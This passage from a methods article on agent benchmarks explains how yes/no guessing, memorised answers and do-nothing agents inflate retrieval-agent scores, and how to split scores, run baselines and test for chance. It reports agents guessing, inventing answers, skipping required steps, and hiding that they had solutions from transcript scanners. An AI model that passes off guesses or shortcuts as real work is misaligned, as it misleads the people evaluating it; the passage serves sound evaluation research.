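| After training | 24 | 15 | 20 | 35 |

The training raised correctness from 20% to 28%, although the agent found evidence for far fewer questions. The guess rate rose from 5% (4 of 81) to 20% (20 of 101). Liu and colleagues conclude that the agent was increasingly answering from memory. Bamboogle is small, but the share of correct answers that had support also fell on MuSiQue, another of their benchmarks, from 88.3% to 71.8%.

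A high guess rate also makes it harder to tell good searchers from bad ones. If two agents differ only in r, their scores differ by (a − g) times that difference. Suppose one agent finds the records for 90% of questions and the other for 50%. With Liu and Zhu's values, their scores differ by 0.4 × (0.738 − 0.022), or about 29 points. If g were 50%, they would differ by less than 10 points.

The difference a − g also affects training. Methods such as Search-R1 have the model attempt each question several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. Liu and colleagues prove that, within each group, the total credit for attempts that found the answer text is proportional to a − g. If the model can often answer from memory, finding evidence earns little credit. If g exceeds a, training penalises the attempts that found the evidence.

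### The guess rate on yes/no questions

For binary questions, the guess rate follows from two numbers. Let p be the share of questions whose true answer is "yes", and s the rate at which the agent says "yes" when it lacks the records. The agent is right if the truth is "yes" and it says "yes", or if the truth is "no" and it says "no":

g = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − s)

If the agent flips a coin, s is 0.5 and g is 0.5 for any value of p. If the true answers are evenly split, p is 0.5 and g is 0.5 for any value of s, so the agent gains nothing by favoring one answer. If the split is uneven, the agent does best by always giving the more common answer. For example, if 30% of the true answers are "yes", an agent that always says "no" is right 70% of the time. An agent that says "yes" 30% of the time, matching the base rate, is right only 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time.

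The formula assumes that the agent's choice is unrelated to the true answer. A hint in the wording breaks that assumption and can raise g above 70%. Also, p must be calculated from the questions where the agent didn't receive the records, not from the whole benchmark. For existence questions like the warfarin one, p is 1 at zero recall, so g equals s.

Now consider a group of questions with a recall of zero. Binary questions make up 60% of the group, and the true answer to 70% of them is "no". The other 40% are open questions, on which the agent succeeds 2% of the time, close to the rate that Liu and Zhu found. The zero-recall accuracy of an agent that always says "no" to binary questions is

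0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.428

and for an agent that flips a coin it is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.308

The result depends heavily on how many of the questions are binary.

| Agent's habit on binary questions | Accuracy, 60% binary | Accuracy, 10% binary |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 42.8% | 8.8% |
| Coin flip | 30.8% | 6.8% |
| Always "yes" | 18.8% | 4.8% |

When only 10% of the questions are yes/no, guessing by coin flip adds 5 points to the score. The medication scores in FHIR-AgentBench, 5% and 10%, are in this range.

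Abstaining lowers accuracy further. If the coin-flipping agent declined to answer half of the binary questions in the 60% group, its accuracy would fall from 30.8% to 15.8%.

The effect on the benchmark's total score also depends on how often retrieval fails. At the 42.8% guess rate above, an agent that always says "no" gains about 4 points overall if it lacks the records for 10% of questions, and about 21 points if it lacks them for half.

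### What repeated attempts do to a guess

Researchers often run each question several times because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. They can report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, this is 1 − (1 − q)^k. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives the formula for pass^k as q^k.

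On a binary question, a coin-flipping agent succeeds at least once in five attempts with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%. It succeeds all five times with probability 0.5^5, or 3%. An agent that always says "no" is right on all five attempts or on none, so extra attempts don't improve its score. The following scores are for the group with 60% binary questions, assuming that every attempt at an open question has an independent 2% chance of success.

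| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 30.8% | 62.0% | 1.9% |
| Always "no" | 42.8% | 45.8% | 42.0% |

Neither agent has seen any evidence, but the one that always says "no" scores 12 points higher than the coin flipper on one attempt and 16 points lower on pass@5.

The pass@k measure makes sense when someone can pick out the successful attempt. *τ-bench* gives the example of writing code, where tests can show which program works. A doctor with three "yes" answers and two "no" answers has no test to show which answer is right. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), which trains models to reason, leaves purely multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@k results.

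Chance success is also possible with more than two or four options. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) examined a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers among them. A model without special training solved every problem at least once when given 8,192 attempts at each.

Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They compare a model that has a 50% chance on every problem with one that always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 50% on a single attempt. If τ is 0.8, the first model scores 0% and the second still scores 50%.

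Cover@τ and pass^k detect an agent that flips a coin, but not one that always gives the same answer. In the example above, an agent that always says "no" scores 70% on the binary questions at any value of τ. A majority vote over several attempts can strengthen a bias toward one answer. An agent that says "no" at random 70% of the time is right on 58% of these questions in a single attempt. If it answers each question five times and submits the more frequent answer, it says "no" more often and is right on 63%.

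## Finding the problem by splitting the scores

An agent's overall score combines answers based on the needed records with answers that aren't. Researchers can separate the two using the logs of an ordinary run if the logs include, for every question, the retrieved records, the agent's final answer and the reference answer.

### A step-by-step procedure

An evaluator can first set aside the empty questions, which have no gold records and so no recall. The evaluator can then sort the rest by whether the agent retrieved none, some or all of the gold records, and count the correct answers in each group. Here are invented results for 500 questions about hospital patients.

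| Gold records retrieved | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 255 | 85% |
| Some | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| None | 120 | 42 | 35% |
| Total | 500 | 337 | 67% |

The agent retrieved no gold record for 120 questions and still answered 42 of them correctly, so its zero-recall accuracy is 35%. Those 42 make up one in eight of its correct answers.

Next, split the 120 questions by type of answer.

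| Answer type | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 70 | 36 | 51% |
| Other two-option (e.g. "admission" or "discharge") | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Number | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Name or date | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| List | 5 | 0 | 0% |

When its search failed, the agent got almost none of the open questions right, but about half of those with two possible answers, as expected from guessing. A single score for each answer type would hide this. Suppose the benchmark has 250 yes/no questions, and the agent correctly answered 36 of the 70 where its search failed and 158 of the other 180. Its yes/no score is (36 + 158) ÷ 250 = 78%, compared with 57% on everything else, so yes/no questions look like its strongest category.

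Then split the yes/no questions by their true answer. Suppose three agents each found no gold records for the same 70 questions.

| True answer | Questions | Agent A correct | Agent B correct | Agent C correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30 | 15 | 1 | 26 |
| No | 40 | 21 | 35 | 34 |
| Total | 70 | 36 (51%) | 36 (51%) | 60 (86%) |

Agents A and B have the same score, but A is right about half the time whichever answer is true, while B nearly always says "no". An agent with no information about the answer says "yes" about equally often when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no", however biased it is. Comparing these two rates therefore shows whether an agent has any information. The rates are 50% and 48% for A, 3% and 13% for B, and 87% and 15% for C. Agent C must have learned something from the question's wording, its own training or a record that isn't on the gold list.

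Finally, it helps to split scores by record type while keeping the split by answer type. Scores by record type show where an agent's search fails, but they cannot show that it guessed. If an agent finds no gold record for 40 questions about lab results and answers 20 correctly, it may have guessed on 40 yes/no questions, or it may have got 20 yes/no questions wrong and answered 20 open questions correctly from discharge summaries. A low score doesn't rule out guessing either. An agent that answers 10 of 100 questions correctly may have guessed on 20 yes/no questions, got half of them right and failed on 80 open ones. So the breakdown by record type that Lee and colleagues published cannot confirm their explanation that agents were right by chance.

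### The pattern each route leaves

| How the agent got the right answer | Yes/no questions at zero recall | Open questions at zero recall | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | About half right, whichever answer is true | Almost none right | Answers change from run to run |
| Saying "no" after a failed search | Right when the truth is "no", wrong when it is "yes" | Almost none right | High accuracy on empty questions |
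| Knowing the answer from training | Mostly right for both answers | Many right | Correct answers cluster on well-known facts |
| Finding the answer in another record | Mostly right for both answers | Many right | The answer appears in the retrieved text |
| Finding gold records that the recall measure misses | Mostly right for both answers | Many right | Precision is above zero while recall is zero |

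Real agents mix these routes, so the scores on a group of questions will rarely match one row exactly. An agent that knows some answers and guesses the rest will score between 50% and 100% on yes/no questions.

The results should list questions with no gold records separately. As the warfarin example showed, an agent that says "no" by default gets existence questions right only when no record exists. If a benchmark averages these questions with those that have gold records, the agent could still get a respectable score.

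The split separates guessing from the last three routes better than it separates those three from one another. Runs with the evidence withheld can identify answers the model already knew. For numerical answers, a program can check whether the figure appears in the text the agent retrieved. *Beyond Top-K*, which compares ways of searching a 780-page financial report, uses this check and finds that in 43% to 72% of answers, depending on the system, every figure had support. The check doesn't work on a bare "yes" or "no", which contains no figure.

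### Deciding what counts as retrieved

The group with some gold records is hard to interpret, because one record may settle the question or leave it open. Liu, Zhu and colleagues make finer distinctions, using the two levels of evidence labels in BrowseComp-Plus. They divide an agent's failures into four kinds:

- The agent found no related evidence at all.
- It found related evidence but no gold document.
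- It found some of the gold documents.
- It found all of them and still failed.

They count the first two kinds as search failures and the last two as failures to use the evidence. Search failures made up 52% to 64% of all failures for five of their six agents. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, 52% of failures came after it had found a gold document. DeepSeek V4 Pro was almost as accurate as Kimi K2.6, at 68.6% compared with 69.2%, but most of its failures were search failures.

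The same four groups also apply to correct answers. An agent that answers correctly from related evidence belongs in a different group from one that answers correctly after finding nothing relevant, although both have zero recall on the gold list.

Researchers must also decide how to count runs that end without an answer. Tongyi DeepResearch, another of the six agents, failed to finish 38% of its runs, mostly because it ran out of context. Search failures make up 57% of its failures if those runs count and 39% if they don't. Unfinished runs also lower zero-recall accuracy. An agent that guesses at random on yes/no questions but crashes on half of them would score about 25%, which could be mistaken for a low guess rate. Reporting the numbers of correct, wrong, declined and unfinished runs separately avoids the problem.

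"Retrieved" should cover everything the model could see when it answered. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AWM*, studied an agent that takes notes as it looks through long documents. After each run, they gave a second model the question and the notes, but not the pages, and checked whether it could answer. The agent answered 172 of 500 questions correctly, but for 43 of those 172 (25%), its notes were not enough.

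When the researchers supplied the gold pages for every question, the share of correct answers that looked unsupported rose to 42.5% (77 of 181). The agent had access to the right evidence for all 77 but had written poor notes. A note such as "the chart shows trends" doesn't help a reader who needs a particular percentage. A breakdown based only on the notes would have classed these 77 answers as unsupported.

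Zhou and colleagues' test is useful when a benchmark has no gold list. On yes/no questions, however, it will class many unsupported answers as supported, because a second model given useless notes will still guess right about half the time.

For questions on the open web, where no gold list exists, Liu, Zhu and colleagues instead have a language model read each run and evaluate whether the facts the agent gathered are enough to answer the question. Using this method on 200 questions and four agents, they attributed 68% to 88% of errors to search failures. The language model can make mistakes, but it evaluates the evidence rather than the final answer, so the method can be used on yes/no questions.

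### Results on open questions

Zero-recall accuracy is hard to compare across agents, because each agent fails to find records for a different set of questions. A good searcher may fail only on the hardest questions, whose answers are also hard to guess. Comparing agents on the same questions avoids this problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues did this to get their figures of 73.8% with a gold document and 2.2% without.

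The agents had found about 92% of the gold documents on average when they answered correctly, and 27% to 45% when they answered incorrectly.

*What Should an Agent Remember?* has a simpler design, with exactly one gold record per question. Besides the run described earlier, the study gave its small model other selections from a stream of ten invented facts. The published percentages correspond to these counts.

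| What the model received | Correct when the needed fact was included | Correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| The three most recent facts | 65 of 92 (71%) | 5 of 208 (2%) |
| Up to three stored facts, chosen to match the question | 104 of 142 (73%) | 5 of 158 (3%) |
| All ten facts | 221 of 300 (74%) | – |
| Nothing | – | 0 of 300 (0%) |

The model's accuracy when it has the needed fact is nearly constant, so its overall score is about 0.73 times its recall. On yes/no questions, where it would guess right half the time without the needed fact, its score with the matching facts would be about 61% instead of 36%.

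The study covers one small model and very simple sentences, but Zhou and colleagues found a similarly low rate on real documents. When they removed the agent's notes, only 2.8% of the final answers were correct.

Open questions do not always have such low zero-recall accuracy. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebDetective, 200 questions that an agent answers by following links through a modified copy of Wikipedia. In one question, the agent has to name the father of the footballer Kane Cornes. The direct link to the answer is missing, so the agent has to go from Cornes to his brother, then to his brother's stepmother, and then to her husband. The copy hides each name in the chain until the agent has visited the page before it.

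To separate failures to find the evidence from failures to use it, Song and colleagues first check whether the agent had enough knowledge to answer. The agent passes if it visited every page in the chain, or if the model can supply the missing facts from memory when asked about them one at a time. It also passes if it took another path and a judge model can answer the question from the pages it visited. They then record whether the agent answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined.

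The paper reports summary scores for 25 models, and the counts behind them can be inferred. These are the results for four models from 2025.

| Model | Enough knowledge: correct / wrong / declined | Not enough: correct / wrong / declined | Accuracy with enough | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 83 / 56 / 3 | 29 / 26 / 3 | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 88 / 69 / 1 | 13 / 27 / 2 | 56% | 31% |
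| Grok-4 | 84 / 34 / 30 | 17 / 16 / 19 | 57% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 / 17 / 4 | 37 / 108 / 23 | 34% | 22% |

GPT-5 and Grok-4 have the same overall score of 101 correct answers. But GPT-5 gave 96 wrong answers and Grok-4 only 50, because Grok-4 declined to answer far more often. GPT-5 had enough knowledge to answer 70 of the 99 questions it didn't get right, so better search alone would not have fixed most of its failures. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b had enough knowledge for only 21 of the 152 questions it didn't get right.

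Song and colleagues describe correct answers given without enough knowledge as "correct by luck", but guesses at the names of people and albums would not be right half the time. More likely, o3-Pro already knew many of the answers, even though it could not supply every link in the chain. Song and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from memory, but they checked with only one model, Qwen3-235B. Some agents may also have found evidence that the sufficiency test missed.

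Song and colleagues treat some of these answers as legitimate in their separate search score, which gives credit when an agent searched, answered correctly and took no more steps than the reference path. o3-Pro earned this credit for 14 of the 29 answers it got right without enough knowledge.

High zero-recall accuracy on open questions points to memory or unlisted evidence, because guessing rarely works, but on yes/no questions it could come from any of the routes in the table above.

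### Small groups

Each split leaves fewer questions per group, and small groups give unreliable percentages. An exact binomial test gives the probability that an agent would do at least this well by guessing. If an agent answers k of n questions correctly and its guess rate is g, the probability of k or more correct answers is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) · g^j · (1 − g)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

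where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions from n. For a coin flipper, g is 0.5. On 35 questions, the probability of 24 or more correct answers is about 2%, and so is the probability of 11 or fewer. A coin flipper therefore gets between 12 and 23 right about 96% of the time.

| Questions in the group | Usual range for a coin flipper | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 to 6 | 14% to 86% |
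| 35 | 12 to 23 | 34% to 66% |
| 70 | 27 to 43 | 39% to 61% |
| 200 | 86 to 114 | 43% to 57% |
| 1,000 | 469 to 531 | 47% to 53% |

A score within the range is consistent with guessing but does not prove it. An agent with a true accuracy of 65% would also score 23 or less on 35 questions about 60% of the time. Some scores in the range are better explained by the records the agents found. In FHIR-AgentBench, two single-turn agents each answered 15 of the 35 diagnosis questions correctly, and a third answered 13. Their recall scores correspond to finding the gold records for 14 questions for the first two agents and 12 for the third. If they were right whenever they had the records, each agent got only one correct answer by luck.

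A score of zero is also weak evidence when the group is small. An agent that answers a third of such questions correctly in the long run has about a 6% chance of getting all 7 wrong.

The test also requires the right value of g. If 70% of the true answers are "no", an agent that always says "no" will score far above the coin flipper's range on 200 questions without using any evidence. Fisher's exact test avoids this problem by testing whether the agent's answers are related to the true answers. In the invented example above, it would show a strong relationship for agent C and none for A or B.

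Both tests assume that the questions are independent, but many questions in FHIR-AgentBench share a template, so a group of 35 may contain only a few distinct ones. If an agent's habit happens to suit one template, the agent will get many questions from that template right. Researchers can check for this by counting how many templates the correct answers come from.

Testing many groups also increases the risk that one will look unusual by chance. Among 25 groups of 35 coin flips, about one will have fewer than 12 or more than 23 heads.

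*Beyond Top-K* handles small groups carefully. Its 51 questions fall into six categories of 2 to 24 questions each. It gives a confidence interval for each overall score (for example, 45% to 71% for a system that answered 30 of the 51 correctly) and reports results for the five unanswerable questions as counts rather than rates. It also corrects for the number of comparisons and states that the benchmark can reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more.

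To compare two systems, the paper uses an exact McNemar test, which counts only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. If the systems are equally good, each should win about half of these. The paper's own system beat BM25, a standard keyword search method, on 13 questions and lost on 9. Flipping a fair coin 22 times would give a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the result does not show that either system is better.

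### Reading transcripts for signs of guessing

The splits show how many answers an agent got right without the records, and a transcript can show how the agent reached a particular answer. In the invented benchmark, a researcher could read all 42 transcripts in which the agent answered correctly without finding a gold record, but larger benchmarks produce too many such transcripts to read.

Mohl and colleagues, whose co-authors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether language models could do the reading. Their scanners give each transcript a score from 0 to 3 for guessing:

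- **0:** The task makes guessing extremely unlikely to work, for example because the agent has to write a working program.
- **1:** Guessing is possible in principle but unreasonable in practice.
- **2:** There are so few possible answers that random or partly informed guessing would often succeed.
- **3:** The agent clearly guessed or inferred the answer instead of doing the task, and this was enough to get it.

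In one transcript, an agent had to name the country with the highest value in a plot. It couldn't read the plot but saw that the data covered only two countries, so it wrote that it would guess Colombia.

Mohl and colleagues ran the guessing scanner on 256 transcripts and had people grade 79 of them. The graders gave 19 of the 79 a score of 2 or 3. The GPT-5.4 scanner flagged 18 of these 19, but also 11 of the other 60. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner flagged only 9 of the 19, and 4 of the other 60. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that the GPT-5.4 scanner catches 93% of cases and that about 62% of its flags are correct. The graders could see the scanners' output, which may have made the agreement look better than it was.

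The scanners found several guessable questions in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers. The benchmark accepts only a specific answer, but questions about details such as the color of a line or the label on an axis often have few realistic answers. Some agents skipped the analysis and reported a p-value as "<0.05" because papers commonly do. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, requires a program that outputs a single digit, so a made-up answer has a 10% chance of being right. One agent submitted a made-up answer and failed the task.

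Transcripts can also reveal other ways that agents reach correct answers. A CORE-Bench task asked an agent to run three scripts and read two labels from the resulting plot. The agent found the labels in the plotting code and never ran the scripts. In a cybersecurity test, an agent used a program's secret key without looking it up, apparently because it remembered the key from training. Both would have counted as ordinary successes in the overall scores.

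Researchers need to change the guessing scale before using it on yes/no questions. A score of 3 describes what the agent did, but a score of 2 describes the question, so any yes/no question has few enough answers for a 2 even if the agent found every record and read it correctly. The scanner flagged most questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, because they have so few possible answers. Mohl and colleagues recommend a separate scanner for each criterion. For yes/no questions, the useful one would ignore the number of possible answers and check only for evidence that the agent guessed.

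Even a good scanner can check only what the agent wrote, and an agent that finds nothing and replies "no" may not mention that it is guessing. Mohl and colleagues saw a similar problem when they secretly gave agents the correct solutions to some tasks, sometimes with instructions not to reveal them. The transcripts rarely contained clear signs that the agents had the solutions.

Finding no problems in a sample of transcripts therefore gives limited assurance, and less of it the more problems the reader misses. Mohl and colleagues calculate how many transcripts a reader must check without finding a problem to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all transcripts have one. The answer is 59 if the reader catches every problem, about 75 if the reader catches 80%, and about 120 if the reader catches half.

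## Measuring how much can be answered with no evidence

When an agent is right without the gold records, it may have found the answer in another record or not needed a record. Splitting the scores can't always distinguish these cases, but a no-evidence baseline helps. This baseline is the score of a system that answers the benchmark's questions without access to any records, so its correct answers can't come from a search.

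Researchers can run several such baselines, each of which captures a different way of being right.

| Baseline | What its score measures |
|---|---|
| A random choice among the possible answers | How easy the questions are to guess blindly |
| Always "no" (or "none" or "0") | How much an agent gains by treating every search as if it had found nothing |
| The most common answer for each kind of question | How predictable the answers are |
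| The same model, given only the question | What memory, hints in the wording and guessing achieve together |
| An agent that takes no action | Whether the scoring rewards an empty response |

### Baselines that need no model

A short script can calculate the random, always-"no" and most-common-answer baselines from the reference answers. Suppose a hospital benchmark has 250 yes/no questions, 50 from each of five templates.

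| Template | True answer "yes" | True answer "no" | Correct if always given the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 190 |

A coin flip gets about 125 of the 250 questions right (50%), always answering "no" gets 150 (60%), and giving the more common answer for each of the five templates gets 190 (76%). An agent that scores 75% is therefore well above the coin flip but slightly below the third method. A language model hasn't been shown the more common answer for each template, but it can often guess it. For example, if template 1 asks whether a patient had a rare complication, "no" is the natural guess.

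Researchers should work out the most common answers from a separate set of questions. Otherwise, a template with only one question counts as perfectly predictable, because its only answer is also its most common one. Researchers should also report these baselines by answer type. If the same benchmark also has 250 open questions, always saying "no" scores only 30% overall, which hides the 60% on yes/no questions.

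### An agent that takes no action

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran τ-bench with an agent that does nothing. Some customers in the benchmark ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the company's database unchanged. The benchmark checks the database, so an agent that never responds also passes these tasks.

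| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6% |
| Outputs all the data it can access | 40% | 9.6% |

An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passed 35% of the airline tasks. The do-nothing agent and an agent that always says "no" both keep the same score when researchers require success on all of several attempts. The agent that outputs everything does slightly better than the do-nothing agent because a few tasks check only whether the reply contains certain text.

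Whether a blank reply to an empty question counts as correct depends on the judge. WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents, includes impossible tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that the judge model accepted an empty reply. An agent can get credit on these tasks, as on empty questions, without looking anything up. If the judge in FHIR-AgentBench also accepted empty replies, an agent that did nothing could score up to 24%.

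The paper includes a checklist for benchmark designers, available on a single page as UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*. One item is to report the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, met this requirement, by reporting the results of a search engine. The lab has since released a patch for τ-bench that stops a do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38%.

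A do-nothing score of zero shows only that blank replies earn no credit. An agent could still guess "no" on the potassium question and be right.

### Giving the model only the question

A question-only run, also called a closed-book run, should keep the main run's questions, model, settings, answer format and judge, and remove only the records and the tools for searching them. For example, the closed-book run in *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, uses the same answering prompt as the main evaluation, except for instructions to rely on prior knowledge and to abstain if the model can't determine the answer with confidence.

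A model's score can depend heavily on whether it may abstain, so comparing runs with and without that option helps separate lucky guesses from other correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions without records. When told to guess, it gets 62 right. When allowed to say "unknown", it gets 24 right and 2 wrong, and declines the other 74. Coin flips on those 74 would add about 37 correct answers, for a total of about 61, close to the 62 from the first run. This suggests that the model can answer about a quarter of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest.

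RECON uses its closed-book run to remove questions that are too easy to answer from prior knowledge. Three models attempt all 1,604 questions, and the filter flags a question if at least two of them answer correctly. The final set has 1,414 questions. The paper also reports the three models' scores on that set without records, with the caveat that these scores are biased downward because the filter selected questions that these models mostly failed.

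The bias could be large for yes/no questions. If three models flipped coins instead of abstaining, at least two would be right on half of the questions, and the filter would remove that half. On the remaining questions, only 25% of the models' original answers would be correct, although new coin flips would be right 50% of the time. RECON reduces the problem by letting the models abstain, but a fair baseline needs a model that wasn't used for the filtering.

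Researchers can also run a closed-book baseline for retrieval recall. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the earlier papers that inspired a piece of research. In its closed-book run, the model has no tools and names up to 30 papers from memory. The benchmark searches for each title and takes the top result as the model's answer, however poor the match, so a half-remembered title can still earn credit. The run measures how much of an agent's recall could come from memory, which means high recall is not always evidence of a good search.

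### The guessing test in MADQA

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDFs, including annual reports, police records and restaurant menus. To find out how many answers a model could guess, the researchers gave six models the test questions without the documents. In the prompt, they required an answer to every question and told the models to pick randomly between "yes" and "no" and to guess names, dates and numbers from common patterns.

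GPT-5 Mini, one of the six models, then sorted all the correct guesses by type. The last column gives the same models' scores when they could search the documents, from *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections* (Borchmann, 2026).

| Model | Correct guesses | Yes/no | Other two-option | All other questions | Score with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75 (15.2%) | 19 | 15 | 41 | 77.7% |
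| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 (13.1%) | 15 | 17 | 33 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 (10.7%) | 16 | 13 | 24 | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 (9.7%) | 13 | 14 | 21 | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47 (9.5%) | 14 | 13 | 20 | 66.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 (9.1%) | 16 | 16 | 13 | 68.2% |

The models guessed 11.2% of the answers correctly on average. The paper attributes about 3 percentage points of this to chance on two-option questions and about 8 to facts the models had memorised. It also reports that the models answered more than 50% of the two-option questions correctly, which would mean they had memorised some of those answers too.

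The published figures don't establish this split. All six models faced the same two-option questions, so coin flipping should produce the same expected score for each. But the paper's estimates of chance range from 2.7% to 3.4%, because each is half of that model's correct two-option guesses. GPT-5, for example, got 34 of these questions right. Half of 34 is 17, which is 3.4% of the 495 questions that the percentages imply. The right figure would be half of all the two-option questions, including those the model got wrong. Under the paper's method, a model that flipped coins on these questions would appear to do twice as well as chance.

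The models got an average of 30 two-option questions right. The paper does not give the total number of these questions, which matters for interpreting that average.

| Two-option questions in the test | Accuracy on them | Points from chance | Points from memory and informed guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 6 | 5 |
| 40 | 75% | 4 | 7 |

The models may well have beaten 50%, but showing it requires that total.

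The correct guesses on all other questions, about 5% of the test, are better evidence of memory. For example, GPT-5 correctly gave 1934 as the year a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened. But some of these answers may have come from the wording of the questions. GPT-5 correctly expanded "MOTCA" as the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, but the question mentioned Afghan ministries.

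GPT-5's guess rate of 15.2% applies only where the search failed, so guesses did not necessarily supply 15.2 points of its 77.7% score. If the search failed on a quarter of the questions, and those were as easy to guess as the rest, guessing would add only about 4 points (0.25 × 15.2).

### Removing the search results

*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen-3 8B, on 200 HotpotQA questions with and without search results. The model answered 58% correctly with five retrieved passages and 22% (44 questions) with none. Those 44 correct answers had no supporting passage, so the paper's measure of whether an answer rests on the right passages was zero by construction.

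Guessing "yes" or "no" probably explains few of the 44 correct answers. About 6% of the HotpotQA questions that Liu and colleagues audited were yes/no questions. At that rate, the 200 questions would include about 12, and random guessing would get about 6 right. Other questions offer two named options, such as which of two musical acts has the higher ratio of instruments to people, and are just as easy to guess. The rest of the 44 must have come mainly from memory or informed guesses.

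In a separate run on 200 HotpotQA questions, Jain and Vedam removed one passage, usually one that the model had relied on. Accuracy fell from 58.5% to 28.5%, not far above the 22% with no passages. An agent that finds some of the gold records may therefore do little better than one that finds none, if it misses a record needed for the answer.

Larger models retain much more information from training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) disabled the search tools of several agents and tested them on existing benchmarks, including BrowseComp, which has questions about facts that are hard to find on the web.

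| Model | BrowseComp score without search | Points added by search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 28.5 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4 | 49.4 | 69.8 |

The two models' final scores are about 3 points apart, but search adds far more to DeepSeek's. On BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart, Kimi K2.6 scored 62.0 without searching, and random guessing cannot explain such scores on open questions.

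These results seem to conflict with Liu and Zhu's finding that agents without a gold document answered only 2.2% of questions correctly, since their questions also come from BrowseComp. The models and the selection of questions differ, but another reason may be that an agent that already suspects the answer can search for it by name and easily find the gold document. Its answer then counts as one with evidence, even though the agent could have given it without searching. Low zero-recall accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark is hard to answer from memory.

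### When a high score without evidence isn't luck

On a yes/no question, a remembered answer looks the same as a lucky guess. Brilli and Georgila (2026) separated the two in *Identity or Evidence?* by asking a model both to predict an outcome and to recall it.

The researchers wrote 286 questions about drug development. Each question names a gene and a disease, and asks whether a drug programme targeting that gene advanced beyond Phase II, the middle stage of clinical trials. Each comes with a dossier of mostly genetic evidence. Claude Opus 5 answered the questions under several conditions.

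| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The names and the dossier | 78.3% |
| The names without the dossier | 83.6% |
| The dossier, with codes in place of the names | 53.1% |
| Always giving the more common answer (no model) | 52.1% |

Without the dossier, the model answered 239 of the 286 questions correctly. The chance of getting more than 170 right by flipping a coin is less than one in a thousand.

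The dossier was weak evidence. A simple statistical model trained on its genetic data scored 49.5% on the same pairs, no better than chance. But Claude Opus 5 could use clear evidence. Its accuracy rose to 96.2% when Brilli and Georgila inserted a line that gave the right answer 95% of the time. They caution against concluding that the dossier itself did harm, because removing it changed the length and format of the prompt.

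To find out where the correct answers came from, they then asked the model what the drug database recorded about each pair, and allowed it to say "unknown". It gave an answer for 238 pairs. On those pairs, its recollections were 83.6% correct and its earlier predictions without the dossier were 84.9% correct. The two agreed 93.7% of the time, which corresponds to these counts:

| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
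|---|---|---|
| **Recollection correct** | 193 | 6 |
| **Recollection wrong** | 9 | 30 |

If the two sets of answers were unrelated, only about 6 pairs would be wrong in both. In fact, 30 were, so the predictions and recollections probably drew on the same knowledge.

That knowledge could still be general biology rather than a memory of the outcome, since a model might reach the same answer by reasoning under both prompts. Brilli and Georgila therefore asked the model how many drug programmes the database listed for each pair, which can't be worked out from biology. Its answers correlated with the true counts (rank correlation 0.65), which suggests that it had some access to the recorded information. But the model was not significantly more likely to predict correctly when it reported recognising a pair, so the study can't show that memory produced any particular prediction.

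The model said "unknown" for 48 pairs. Counting each of these as "did not advance" raises the number of correct recollections from 199 to 234, so this default answer was right for 35 of the 48 (73%), although only about half of all the pairs had that outcome. The model's predictions were right for 37 of the same 48. A high score on these pairs is weak evidence of knowledge, because always answering "did not advance" does almost as well.

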